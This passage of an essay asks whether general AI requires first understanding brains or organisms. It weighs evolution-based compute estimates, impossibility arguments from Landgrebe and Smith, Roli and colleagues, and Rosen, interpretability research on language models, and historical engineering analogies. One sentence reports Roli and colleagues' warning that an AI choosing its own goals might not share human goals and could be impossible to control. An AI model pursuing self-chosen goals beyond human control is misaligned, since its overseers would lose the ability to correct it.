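This is 200 trillion times the estimate for Grok 4. Cotra didn't think AI was likely to need this much, and gave the figure only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

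The estimate of 10⁴¹ is probably too high. Evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and most of those worms had no descendants more intelligent than they were. Evolution's only feedback was which animals left offspring, whereas training can adjust every number in a network after each batch of examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in 2021, arguing that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that a biological total is almost useless for estimating what AI will need.

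But the figure could also be too low. It counts only the computation in nervous systems, and repeating evolution on a computer would require simulating at least some of the bodies and environments that shaped them. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described another problem. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails to on almost every other, so one success doesn't tell us how many attempts it usually takes.

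The physicist Philip Kurian gave a far larger estimate in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (2025). He estimated that organisms whose cells have nuclei could have carried out up to about 10⁶⁰ elementary operations in Earth's history. His argument combines a theoretical limit on how quickly any physical system can change its state with superradiance, a quantum effect in which a group of molecules emits light faster than the same molecules would separately. His group had reported signs of superradiance in protein filaments.

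The paper received a lot of press attention, and Seth Lloyd, who had made a similar estimate for the whole universe, praised its boldness. It seems to have had little influence on AI forecasts. Nobody has shown that cells use superradiance to process information, and an elementary change of state isn't a FLOP. A kilogram of rock does no useful computation, but by the same theoretical limit it could carry out about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second if all its mass counted as energy. At that rate, it would pass Kurian's total for life in about 60 years.

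### Matching a function without copying the mechanism

If someone could simulate a working brain with a certain amount of computation, that amount would be enough to do what the brain does, though less might also be enough. The computation needed to simulate a brain is therefore an upper bound on the computation needed to run an equivalent mind, and a sceptic who wants to show that AGI is out of reach needs a lower bound. An estimate matters more directly to people who plan to emulate a brain, but only if it is for the level of detail their emulation turns out to need.

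Protein folding shows how far below the ceiling a different method can be. Suppose a small protein folds in a millisecond and, with the water around it, has 50,000 atoms. Simulating this atom by atom would take

5 × 10¹¹ × 50,000 × 1,000 = 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

or about as much as a whole cell cycle of syn3A molecule by molecule. AlphaFold can often predict the final shape in a few minutes on one GPU. Three minutes on an A100 is at most about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, several thousand times less. Many biologists need only the shape, so for them the cheaper method does the job.

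AlphaFold takes little computation to run, but developing it depended on decades of experiments. Its developers trained it on well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out in that time. Similarly, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may be enough to run a program as capable as a person, but researchers couldn't work out from that figure how to write the program or how much data they would need to train it.

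## Arguments that living things cannot be modelled at all

Estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain assume that a fast enough computer could do it. Some philosophers and biologists disagree because they think living things or minds differ in kind from anything a computer can run. If they are right, faster chips and better measurements would not help, and AGI on a computer may be impossible.

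### Why Landgrebe and Smith think AGI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have made this case at the greatest length. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* wanted the best technical book arguing against imminent, world-ending AI and settled on theirs. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reason roughly as follows:

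1. Human intelligence depends on the brain and central nervous system, which form a complex system.
2. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that would let it operate inside a computer.
3. A computer can run only what someone has modelled mathematically.
4. AGI is therefore impossible.

Rapaport (2023) writes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that the book also assumes that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.

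*An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) uses "complex" as a technical term. It contrasts complex systems with "logic systems", which include every machine that engineers build.

| | Logic system | Complex system |
|---|---|---|
| Variables needed to describe it | stay the same | change, as when a child learns to swim |
| Behaviour over a long time | visits all its possible states in fixed proportions (it is ergodic), like a piston in a steam engine | follows no lasting pattern, like children in a playground |
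| Effect of surroundings | small: the solar system would work the same way a little nearer to another star | large: a housefly becomes erratic behind a window pane |

To write equations for a system, a modeller has to choose the variables in advance, but a complex system may acquire new ones. Learning a model from data requires a representative sample, which Landgrebe and Smith think no one can draw from a non-ergodic process. They count neural networks as logic systems, regardless of the number of parameters, because each runs a definite algorithm. They conclude that a neural network can't handle a world full of people, animals and weather.

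They deliberately set a low standard for intelligence. Following the roboticist Rodney Brooks, they ask only that a machine move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to stay alive and reproduce, as an insect does. They argue that engineers can't achieve even this, so human-level intelligence is out of reach too. This step resembles the prerequisite claim, though it concerns building something like an ant rather than understanding one. It assumes that abilities come in a single order, with an ant's before a person's. But a chess program can beat any human player without being able to find food, and a system could in principle match people at most cognitive tasks and still lack an insect's abilities.

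Landgrebe and Smith also reject the idea of evolving intelligence inside a computer. They argue that nobody knows how to engineer an animal's drive to survive or how to reproduce the pressures that shaped it. They add that evolution is more complex than the intelligence it produced, so anyone who could imitate evolution could build intelligence directly. But selection can work without a model of what it produces, as it did when farmers bred faster horses and sweeter apples long before anyone knew about genes.

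### How good a model has to be

Mathematicians can describe some non-ergodic processes exactly. Suppose a gambler's money grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. Averaged over a huge number of gamblers, it grows by 5% per toss. But a typical gambler gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each leaves

1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

of the money. After 100 tosses, the average has grown about 130-fold, while the typical gambler has 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of the starting sum. One gambler's history is a poor guide to the average, so the process isn't ergodic, yet the arithmetic is simple. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the rules of this gamble never change, whereas children in a playground keep inventing new ones. Their argument then depends mainly on the claim that new variables appear.

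However, new things in the world don't have to add new variables to the machine's input. Landgrebe and Smith imagine a self-driving car that meets a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball. A camera with a million pixels sends the car a million numbers then, just as it does on an empty road. People also learn about new things through the eyes and nerves they already have. The danger is that a system trained on familiar patterns will misread unfamiliar ones. Engineers know this problem well, and it can cause serious accidents. But it is a matter of degree, and people face it too.

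Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, notes that "cannot" can mean either that nobody currently knows how to do something or that doing it is logically impossible. Showing logical impossibility requires a proof. Alan Turing gave one in 1936 for what is now called the halting problem, showing that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

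Landgrebe and Smith say that the impossibility they claim is mathematical in this sense too, but Rapaport points out that they offer no such proof. Sometimes they claim less. In 2021 they limited their conclusion to "the mathematics which exists today". In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Needing such a revolution would be a huge obstacle, but people who lived before calculus couldn't have imagined that one either. Rapaport also notes that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite as their authority on complex systems describes them as algorithmic.

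Engineers can't rely on mathematics that nobody has invented, so the argument would still matter in practice if AGI needed an accurate model of a complex system. Rapaport doubts that it does, because people get by with rough and incomplete models of the world. Landgrebe and Smith stress that a model of a complex system drifts away from reality faster and faster. Suppose a driver's prediction of another car's position is wrong by 10 centimetres after one second, and the error doubles every second. The prediction is wrong by only 40 centimetres after three seconds, but by 51 metres after ten, which makes it useless. The driver, human or artificial, can look again many times a second and make a new prediction.

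A trained artificial network doesn't have to contain a model of the brain, because training sets the network's parameters to suit the task. Rapaport compares the demand for brain emulation to claiming that a ladder is the only way to reach the moon, when no ladder is long enough but a rocket can get there.

The 2021 version of the argument partly avoids this objection, because in it Landgrebe and Smith also say that nobody can model the machine's surroundings, including the people it talks to. They argue that a language model must fail because recorded conversations are never a representative sample of future ones, and they conclude that machines can't learn to hold real conversations. They also give driving in downtown San Francisco as an example of what AI can't handle. In 2024 Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in the city to the public. In a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen,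 people chatted for five minutes with both a human and GPT-4.5, a language model that had been told to play a character, and judged the model to be the human 73% of the time.

Landgrebe and Smith can reply that Waymo's cars keep to areas the company has mapped in detail, that staff can advise the cars remotely, and that five minutes is a short conversation. In 2021 they predicted only that a machine would fail in some conversation before long, and in a way that people don't. That prediction is hard to test unless they say how often machines should fail. If the failures become rare enough, they will no longer show that general AI is impossible, since people fail too.

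### New uses for an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue from the ability to notice affordances, the opportunities and obstacles in an organism's surroundings, which they see as basic to living things. An engine block, for example, can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can list all the uses of an object, and one use doesn't logically imply another. Knowing that the block is heavy enough to be a paperweight doesn't tell someone whether it has the hard, sharp corner needed to crack a coconut.

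Their argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list those uses in advance.
3. An algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and rules its makers supplied, and with whatever follows from them.
4. No algorithm can therefore find truly new uses, so AGI is impossible for ordinary computer programs.

Roli and colleagues compare a program to a set of LEGO bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways but always according to the same rules. With sticky tape and a cutter, a child can make shapes that the rules don't cover, and they think organisms live in a world of this kind.

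Roli and colleagues argue that putting the program in a robot doesn't help. A robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block may bump into the block and record that it is hard and sharp. But it has no way to know that these properties matter for opening the coconut and that being able to push the block to the left doesn't. If the solution takes several steps and the early ones bring no visible progress, the robot has no rising score to follow and can succeed only by luck. An organism is different because it has to keep itself alive, so some things matter to it. Roli and colleagues think even bacteria can tell what matters to them, in a limited way.

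The argument has a weak point between the second and third steps. Roli and colleagues say that a chess program can surprise people and still be following an algorithm. By the same reasoning, a crow's brain could be following an algorithm even if we can't list all the tricks the crow will invent.

A fixed set of elements is also less restrictive than it sounds. Twenty-six letters and a space can form 27²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁶, different texts of 200 characters. These include every use for an engine block that anyone could explain in 200 characters. A program that produces letters can therefore express any new idea that people can put into words. The hard part is picking out the useful ideas from so many texts, and the robot example is really about that.

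In 2019 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get on top of a box and then ride the box to the hiders' shelter, which the researchers hadn't known was possible in their simulation. Roli and colleagues argue that every discovery in Avida, a program in which digital organisms evolve, was already implicit in the rules the programmers wrote, and their argument would also apply to the hide-and-seek agents. But an engine block's ability to crack coconuts is likewise implicit in the physics of metal and shells. The two cases differ only if living things bring about new rules that the laws of physics don't determine. Roli and colleagues think new rules of interaction arise over time, but their examples don't show that these rules go beyond physics.

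Language models have learned from human writing that hard corners break shells, so a robot controlled by one wouldn't have to search blindly. Roli and colleagues accept that a program with enough such facts can deduce the use of the engine block, but they don't count this as a discovery. By that standard, many human inventions wouldn't count either. A person who knew nothing about hardness or shells would also have to rely on luck.

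Psychologists have a test similar to Roli and colleagues' example. In 2023 Koivisto and Grassini asked 256 people and three AI chatbots for unusual uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher for creativity on average, but the best human ideas matched or beat them. This is only modest evidence against Roli and colleagues, because the chatbots' training text probably contains many odd uses for ropes, and suggesting a use is easier than carrying it out. A fairer test would give a robot an unfamiliar object and a practical problem that nobody has written about.

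### Rosen's circle

Roli and colleagues name the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen as a forerunner, since he had claimed in the 1950s that the behaviour of organisms isn't entirely algorithmic. He began with a puzzle about how an organism makes the things that make its parts. Suppose an enzyme f turns food a into a product b:

f(a) = b

Enzymes wear out, so the cell also needs something, r, that uses b to make more f:

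r(b) = f

But r needs a maker too, and that maker needs another, without end. Rosen's solution was to close the circle. Under certain mathematical conditions, b can do the remaining job and turn f into r:

b(f) = r

Everything in the system that makes something is then itself made by the system. Rosen called this "closure to efficient causation". "Efficient cause" is Aristotle's term for whatever brings a thing about, as a carpenter brings about a table.

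*Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) describes the basic idea as uncontroversial, since it means that an organism must produce its own catalysts. The controversy is over Rosen's inference from it that an organism is not a mechanism and cannot be fully simulated by any computer.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, answered Rosen by writing the closure in lambda calculus, a formal language for computable functions. They concluded that nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating it. As a toy example, a programmer can define three functions so that f always returns b, b always returns r, and r always returns f. All three equations then hold, and the program runs. It isn't alive, and its functions ignore their inputs, but it shows that computers can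 handle circular definitions.

Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) defend Rosen in *Genealogies of organizational closure*. They object that the equations Mossio's team used misrepresent Rosen's scheme. They also argue that if every computation has to finish, the model runs into the halting problem, because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary circular system will close its loops in finite time.

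This second objection isn't convincing. Many useful programs, such as those that run websites, are meant to run until someone switches them off. The halting problem rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program will stop, but it doesn't prevent a computer from simulating a particular system. To simulate a cell, a computer only has to keep calculating the cell's next state from its current one, as it did for the minimal cell JCVI-syn3A until it divided.

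Rosen's defenders and critics also disagree about his definitions. Rubin and colleagues report that Chu and Ho tried to refute his proof in 2006, and that Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie replied in 2007 that they had replaced Rosen's definitions with looser ones. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, instead questions Rosen's treatment of living systems as unchanging over time and independent of what they are made of. Korbak points out that this is a problem for the enactivists who cite Rosen's argument, since they think that cognition depends on a living body and its history.

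"Not computable" can mean several things, and Rubin and colleagues usefully distinguish three:

- No algorithm can produce the system's behaviour.
- No finite set of axioms can capture everything true of the system.
- Computational theories can't explain its meaning or autonomy, even if they predict its behaviour.

Computers would be unable to match what people do only if some human behaviour escaped every possible model. Roli and colleagues describe Rosen's result as a weaker limit. They say that computers may be able to model most of what an organism does, and that some behaviour will always escape any given model, but that modellers can always extend the model to include it. Gödel proved in 1931 that arithmetic has a similar limit, and computers are very good at arithmetic. Rosen's result therefore gives engineers no reason to expect that any particular human ability is out of reach.

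Rosen's favourite example was enzyme folding. Rubin and colleagues still hold that nobody can deduce a protein's final shape from its sequence and physics alone. They call AlphaFold's predictions statistical approximations that depend on structures measured in laboratories. But biologists can use many of those predictions whether or not folding is computable in Rosen's sense.

### What the authors say about language models

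Language models and AI agents have not changed these authors' minds. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the book's core argument, and its publicity presents that argument as already applying to ChatGPT. Jaeger, who wrote the engine-block paper with Roli and Kauffman, calls AI "algorithmic mimicry". In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he discusses judgement as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. If intelligence means solving problems, something first has to judge which problems are relevant.

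Rubin and colleagues give the most detailed answer. They accept that language models do more than manipulate symbols by fixed rules. A model can adapt during a conversation, and an agent can use tools and respond to the results. Some systems keep memories from earlier sessions, and training on people's ratings can give a model stable tendencies that look like goals. But people still supply the objectives, training, hardware and electricity. A cell's enzymes help make the membrane that holds them together, whereas an AI agent's activity doesn't produce the computer it runs on. Rubin and colleagues conclude that these systems only approximate the organisation of living things and have no meaning or autonomy of their own. If this is right, an agent can pursue a goal very well but has nothing to gain or lose from the outcome, so it depends on people to decide what is worth doing.

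This answer relies less on memory than the 2022 paper, in which Roli and colleagues wrote that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs and that none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. A forum discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, includes the reply that a language model's learned weights and the text of its current conversation are such a history. Rubin and colleagues can accept this reply because their argument depends on self-production.

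It isn't clear why thinking should require self-production. A patient in intensive care may depend on machines built by other people to breathe and eat, but can still think clearly. Rubin and colleagues could answer that the patient's cells continue to make their own parts. They would then have to name a cognitive task that a system can't do without self-production. Deciding what to work on over several months, without being told what counts as success, might be a good candidate, and researchers can test AI systems on it.

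Roli and colleagues accept that algorithms may produce powerful AI with fairly general abilities. They also take seriously the objection that their argument may have no practical importance, because observers may be unable to tell a sophisticated imitation from a true agent. They reply that their account explains more about organisms, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt it, but a good enough imitation would still count as AGI. They also warn that an AI that really chose its own goals would not share ours and might be impossible to control, so developers may have good reason not to build one.

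## Whether building something requires understanding it

Most of the argument from biology depends on its third premise, that building a complex thing requires first understanding simpler things of the same kind. Gaps in biologists' knowledge matter to AI only if builders have to fill them first. Developers mostly train today's leading AI systems. The premise would be reasonable if they instead worked out in advance what every part should do, as bridge builders do.

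### Training in place of design

To train a network, developers need a way to measure its errors and a rule for adjusting its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to make the errors smaller. Two weights are enough to show how this works. Suppose a shop sells apples and pears at prices we don't know, and we have only receipts that give the number of each fruit and the total. The network predicts the total as

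total = w₁ × apples + w₂ × pears

We start with arbitrary weights, 0.5 and 1. The first receipt is for one apple and two pears and comes to 8. The network predicts 2.5, which is 5.5 too low. If we measure error by the square of this shortfall, calculus tells us to change each weight in proportion to the shortfall and to the number of fruits it multiplies. With a small step size, the rule is

change in w₁ = 0.1 × shortfall × apples

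change in w₂ = 0.1 × shortfall × pears

so w₁ rises by 0.55 and w₂ by 1.1. The prediction for the same receipt is now 5.25, and the shortfall has halved. A second receipt, for two apples and one pear, comes to 7. If we go back and forth between the two receipts, the weights change like this:

| Receipt | Prediction | Correct total | New w₁ | New w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 apple, 2 pears | 2.50 | 8 | 1.05 | 2.10 |
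| 2 apples, 1 pear | 4.20 | 7 | 1.61 | 2.38 |
| 1 apple, 2 pears | 6.37 | 8 | 1.77 | 2.71 |
| 2 apples, 1 pear | 6.25 | 7 | 1.92 | 2.78 |
| 1 apple, 2 pears | 7.48 | 8 | 1.97 | 2.88 |
| 2 apples, 1 pear | 6.83 | 7 | 2.01 | 2.90 |

The weights are approaching 2 and 3, the shop's prices. Nobody typed those prices in, and the same rule would have produced different weights from different receipts.

Anyone can read the result in this network because each weight is a price. Weights can't be read individually when they act one after another. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second, and the right answer is always six times the input. If both weights start at 1, training in small steps leaves both near 2.45. If they start at 1 and 3, they end near 1.79 and 3.35. Both networks give the right answer, but neither weight can be interpreted without the other.

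Large language models have billions or trillions of weights, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains. Developers set them at random, give the model a vast amount of text, and have it predict the next word trillions of times. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. The developers choose the layout of the network, the text and the measure of error, but not what any particular weight will do. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares training a model to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

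### How much of a trained model researchers can explain

Developers can read every weight in ChatGPT, but *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, published in The Transmitter, points out that this has not given them a deep understanding of how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to gain that understanding by working out which internal parts cause which behaviour.

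One difficulty is that a single artificial neuron often has several unrelated functions. To address this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a second, more readable network to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The second network has 30 million "features" in place of the original's neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something people can name, such as Texas. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others while the model produced an answer.

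When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. The tracing suggested that it worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, though it could also have memorised the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. In another test, the model was writing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and features for the word "rabbit" became active before it began the second line.

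These are mechanistic explanations, since the researchers changed a part and got the result they expected, but they cover only selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that covering a leading model completely might take billions or trillions of features.

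Other researchers are automating the work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that most of the traced diagrams are too large for a person to interpret. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way to automate feature labelling, which had taken a lot of human labour. Even so, Barez and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. Making the readable copy of a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and the leading models are far larger.

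Researchers also run into problems that biologists would recognise. Quanta Magazine reports that when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts sometimes take over its function, and that several separate groups of components may perform exactly the same function. Even tiny networks are hard to explain. Barez and colleagues describe networks that learned simple mathematical operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a few objects. One team published an explanation of how these networks work in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete in 2025.

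Companies were selling language models with billions of weights while researchers were still correcting their accounts of very small networks. This counts directly against the third premise if the "kind" in question is systems that process information. A sceptic can reply that a language model isn't an AGI, and that training may stop working before it produces one. That is possible, but it is a claim about the limits of training, so a sceptic would have to support it by showing what trained systems can't do, and researchers' failure to explain the worm doesn't show that.

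### What the builders of engines and aircraft knew

People who think AI can come before understanding often mention steam engines, which came before thermodynamics, and aircraft, which came before a full account of how birds fly. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, however, quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as writing in April 2025 that the lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". How well the steam engine and aircraft comparisons hold depends on what the builders did understand.

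Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water from a coal mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and physicists stated the laws of thermodynamics in something like their modern form around 1850. But experimenters in the 1600s had already shown that air presses on everything and will push a piston into a vacuum. Newcomen's engine used this. It filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed in cold water to condense the steam, and the air outside pushed the piston down. The cylinder was about 53 centimetres across, with an area of about 0.22 square metres, so a perfect vacuum would have given a force of

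101,000 × 0.22 ≈ 22,000 newtons

or the weight of more than two tonnes. Nobody needs thermodynamics for that calculation. In the 1760s James Watt measured how much steam a model of Newcomen's engine used and found that most of it was wasted on reheating the cylinder after each spray. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. Many scientists then believed that heat was a fluid, and Carnot still used this mistaken idea in his theory.

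The Wright brothers knew even more about their machine. Engineers at the time calculated lift as

lift = k × speed² × wing area × C

where C depends on the shape and angle of the wing and k is a constant for air. The usual value of k was 0.005 in the units they used. When the Wrights' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they expected, they worked out that k was closer to 0.0033, which cuts the predicted lift by a third. They then built a wind tunnel and measured C for dozens of small model wings. Mathematicians were only beginning to work out the modern theory of lift when the Wrights flew in 1903, and the brothers didn't use it.

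Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards regain their balance by twisting their wingtips, so he and his brother built wings that a pilot could twist. This took careful watching but no knowledge of a bird's muscles or nerves. Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020) notes that airplanes fly without looking much like birds, but that biology is probably still the fastest way to learn the principles of intelligence.

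These builders worked without a complete theory or a full explanation of any animal, but they knew what each part of their machine was for. AI developers know a great deal about how to train a network, and they can often forecast how much its errors will shrink with more data and computation. They know much less than Watt or the Wrights did about what the parts of the finished machine do. The comparisons therefore support the view that engineers needn't understand nature's version first, but they give weaker support to the view that engineers can build a machine whose own workings they mostly don't understand. Plant and animal breeding is probably a closer precedent for that.

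Choosing examples only from successes is also a problem. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold without a theory of matter. They failed because chemical reactions can't change one element into another, and they had no way of knowing this. Someone who cites the steam engine needs a separate reason to think AGI is more like a steam engine than like gold from lead. The best reason would be steady progress in what AI systems can do.

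### Why a brain might be simpler to imitate than to explain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the same gap between a learning method and its product exists in the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts out useless to the animal and becomes useful only by learning. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth and steers the learning.

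If Byrnes is right, most of the complexity that neuroscientists find in an adult brain is learned. An engineer who wanted to build a similar system would need the learning algorithm, and training could produce the rest. Byrnes expects that algorithm to be fairly simple because people can learn quantum mechanics, which evolution can't have prepared them for specifically. He thinks the algorithm must therefore rely on very general patterns, such as the fact that things are often made of other things.

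The size of the human genome gives this idea some support. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each letter can carry at most 2 bits of information, which makes 6.2 billion bits. The brain has roughly 200 trillion synapses, so there are

2 × 10¹⁴ / 6.2 × 10⁹ ≈ 32,000

synapses for every bit. The genes can't list the strength of each synapse, and must instead contain rules for growing and adjusting them. But 6.2 billion bits could still hold an extremely complicated set of rules, and even a short program can be very hard to find.

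In his earlier essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes argued that a useful function can be simple even when the mechanism behind it is not. In one of his examples, a 1996 experiment, Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to find a circuit on a reprogrammable chip that could tell a low tone from a high one. The circuit used only 37 logic gates, but it relied on odd physical effects and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. An engineer could distinguish the tones by counting vibrations, since the low tone vibrates once per millisecond and the high tone ten times. Similarly, decades of work haven't fully explained the circuits that drive a lobster's stomach, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code.

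Byrnes concludes that the main principles of human intelligence will be much easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm's nervous system. Any quirk of a worm's neurons might be an accident, or it might help the worm survive something that happens once every five generations, and a researcher has no easy way to tell which. With human intelligence, researchers at least know what they are looking for, such as the ability to hold a conversation or invent a technology. The comparison is a little unfair, because it involves explaining everything about the worm but only selected abilities in the human. But the prerequisite claim is wrong for the same reason, since it requires a full account of an organism when the builder needs only some of its functions.

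Many researchers reject the idea that most of the brain learns from scratch. In an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador says that animals owe their abilities to structures they are born with, and that even human language learning depends on circuits already prepared for it. If so, anyone copying the brain's learning method would also have to copy much more of what evolution built into it. Byrnes accepts that the brain's layout may be complicated, since one study found 180 distinct areas in the cortex, but he thinks engineers could copy the layout from neuroscientists' maps without understanding the reasons for it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his account a remarkable synthesis. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether researchers will understand the learning parts well enough in 5 years or in 100.

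His argument about brains is a hypothesis, but the part most relevant here is already true of language models. Their training rule fits on a page, but nobody has managed to write down what it produces.

### What AI took from biology

The weaker version of the prerequisite claim says only that knowing some biology helps, and the history of AI bears this out. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) starts the story in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a switch that is either on or off. In a simple version, a neuron with two inputs turns on when

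x₁ + x₂ ≥ threshold

where each input is 0 or 1. With a threshold of 2, the neuron computes "and", because both inputs must be on. With a threshold of 1, it computes "or". Networks of such units can perform any logical operation if some inputs can also inhibit. The historian of science Matthew Cobb calls this framework "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems. It was still very useful to engineers. According to The Transmitter, the 1943 paper was the only work John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for the modern computer.

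In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections between neurons grow stronger with use. Frank Rosenblatt drew on this idea for his 1958 perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections based on whether its answers were right. To build it, he needed the idea that learning changes connections, but he did not need to know the chemistry of how synapses change.

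Convolutional networks, which recognise objects in images, owe more to experiments. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats and found that some respond to simple lines and others, further along, to more complex patterns. A convolutional network does something similar by sliding the same few weights across an image. Take the weights −1 and 1 and a row of pixels that changes from dark to light:

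0 0 0 1 1 1

Subtracting each pixel from the one to its right gives

0 0 1 0 0

so the output marks the edge. Later layers combine edges into shapes. Engineers took from Hubel and Wiesel the idea of local detectors arranged in stages. They didn't need a wiring diagram of the cat's brain, which still doesn't exist.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, began with animal behaviour. Around 1900 Edward Thorndike put cats in boxes they could open and found that they gradually repeated whatever had let them out. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a mathematical version that learns from surprise:

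surprise = reward + γ × (value expected next) − (value expected now)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program raises its estimate of the current situation's value when the surprise is positive and lowers it when the surprise is negative. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this surprise matched the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys, so the engineering helped to explain the biology.

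Some of the most important steps in AI owed little to the brain. Quanta Magazine notes that backpropagation, the method for working out how each weight in a deep network affects the error, wasn't directly based on neuroscience. Byrnes writes that biological neurons are widely thought unable to carry it out in its usual form. The transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, moved further from biology. The Transmitter explains that its "attention" step multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward to do with real neurons. These examples weaken the view, quoted in Hurt's *AI and the Human Brain*, that it is no accident that the most biologically inspired models have performed best.

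Biology may well have more to offer AI. In preliminary work in 2024, Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University reported that artificial networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates. But in each of these cases engineers borrowed one idea, sometimes a wrong one, without waiting for a complete account of an organism. Most of the ideas also came from mammals, so the history gives little support to the view that scientists must fully understand bacteria and worms before anyone can build general AI.

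### Making a bacterium from scratch

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a stronger case for caution in the essay *Bioanchors 2*, which likens AGI to a bacterium made from scratch and designed largely independently of natural ones. He argues that a bacterium contains a huge stock of ideas, such as its chemical pathways, which evolution found through an enormous amount of trial and error. Anyone who wants to make one has to get those ideas from somewhere, but he doesn't say that they must understand natural bacteria first.

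He thinks a mind contains a similar stock, and that the usual comparisons hide this. If we think of AI as a student who moves up a grade each year, we will expect it to graduate on schedule. If we think of the bacterium instead, we will be less sure. He imagines a sceptic who mentions that synthetic life can't yet process the sugar fructose. A few months later, someone makes a blob of oil with enzymes that can, and asks whether it is now alive. The sceptic says no, and is accused of moving the goalposts. But fructose was only an example, and passing that test shows little about how much is left to do.

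Benson-Tilsen's most important point is about copying. In 2010, the J. Craig Venter Institute made a living cell with a synthetic genome, but its researchers had copied nearly all the genes from nature, so their success showed little about whether they could design a genome. Benson-Tilsen thinks language models are similar. They can write programs, but they learned from programs and explanations that people had already written, so their performance may be a poor guide to how close developers are to making something that can come up with such ideas itself.

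Work on synthetic cells since then mostly fits his description. The minimal cell of 2016 came from cutting down a natural genome. In 2019 a group in Cambridge, England, gave *E. coli* an entirely synthetic genome of 4 million letters, with more than 18,000 small changes to the DNA sequence that left its proteins the same. Other groups start from purified molecules. They can put DNA, ribosomes and a few dozen proteins inside a fatty bubble and get it to make new proteins, but as of 2025 nobody had reported one that could make all its own parts and keep dividing. By Benson-Tilsen's standard, synthetic life was still far off, and nobody could predict when it would arrive.

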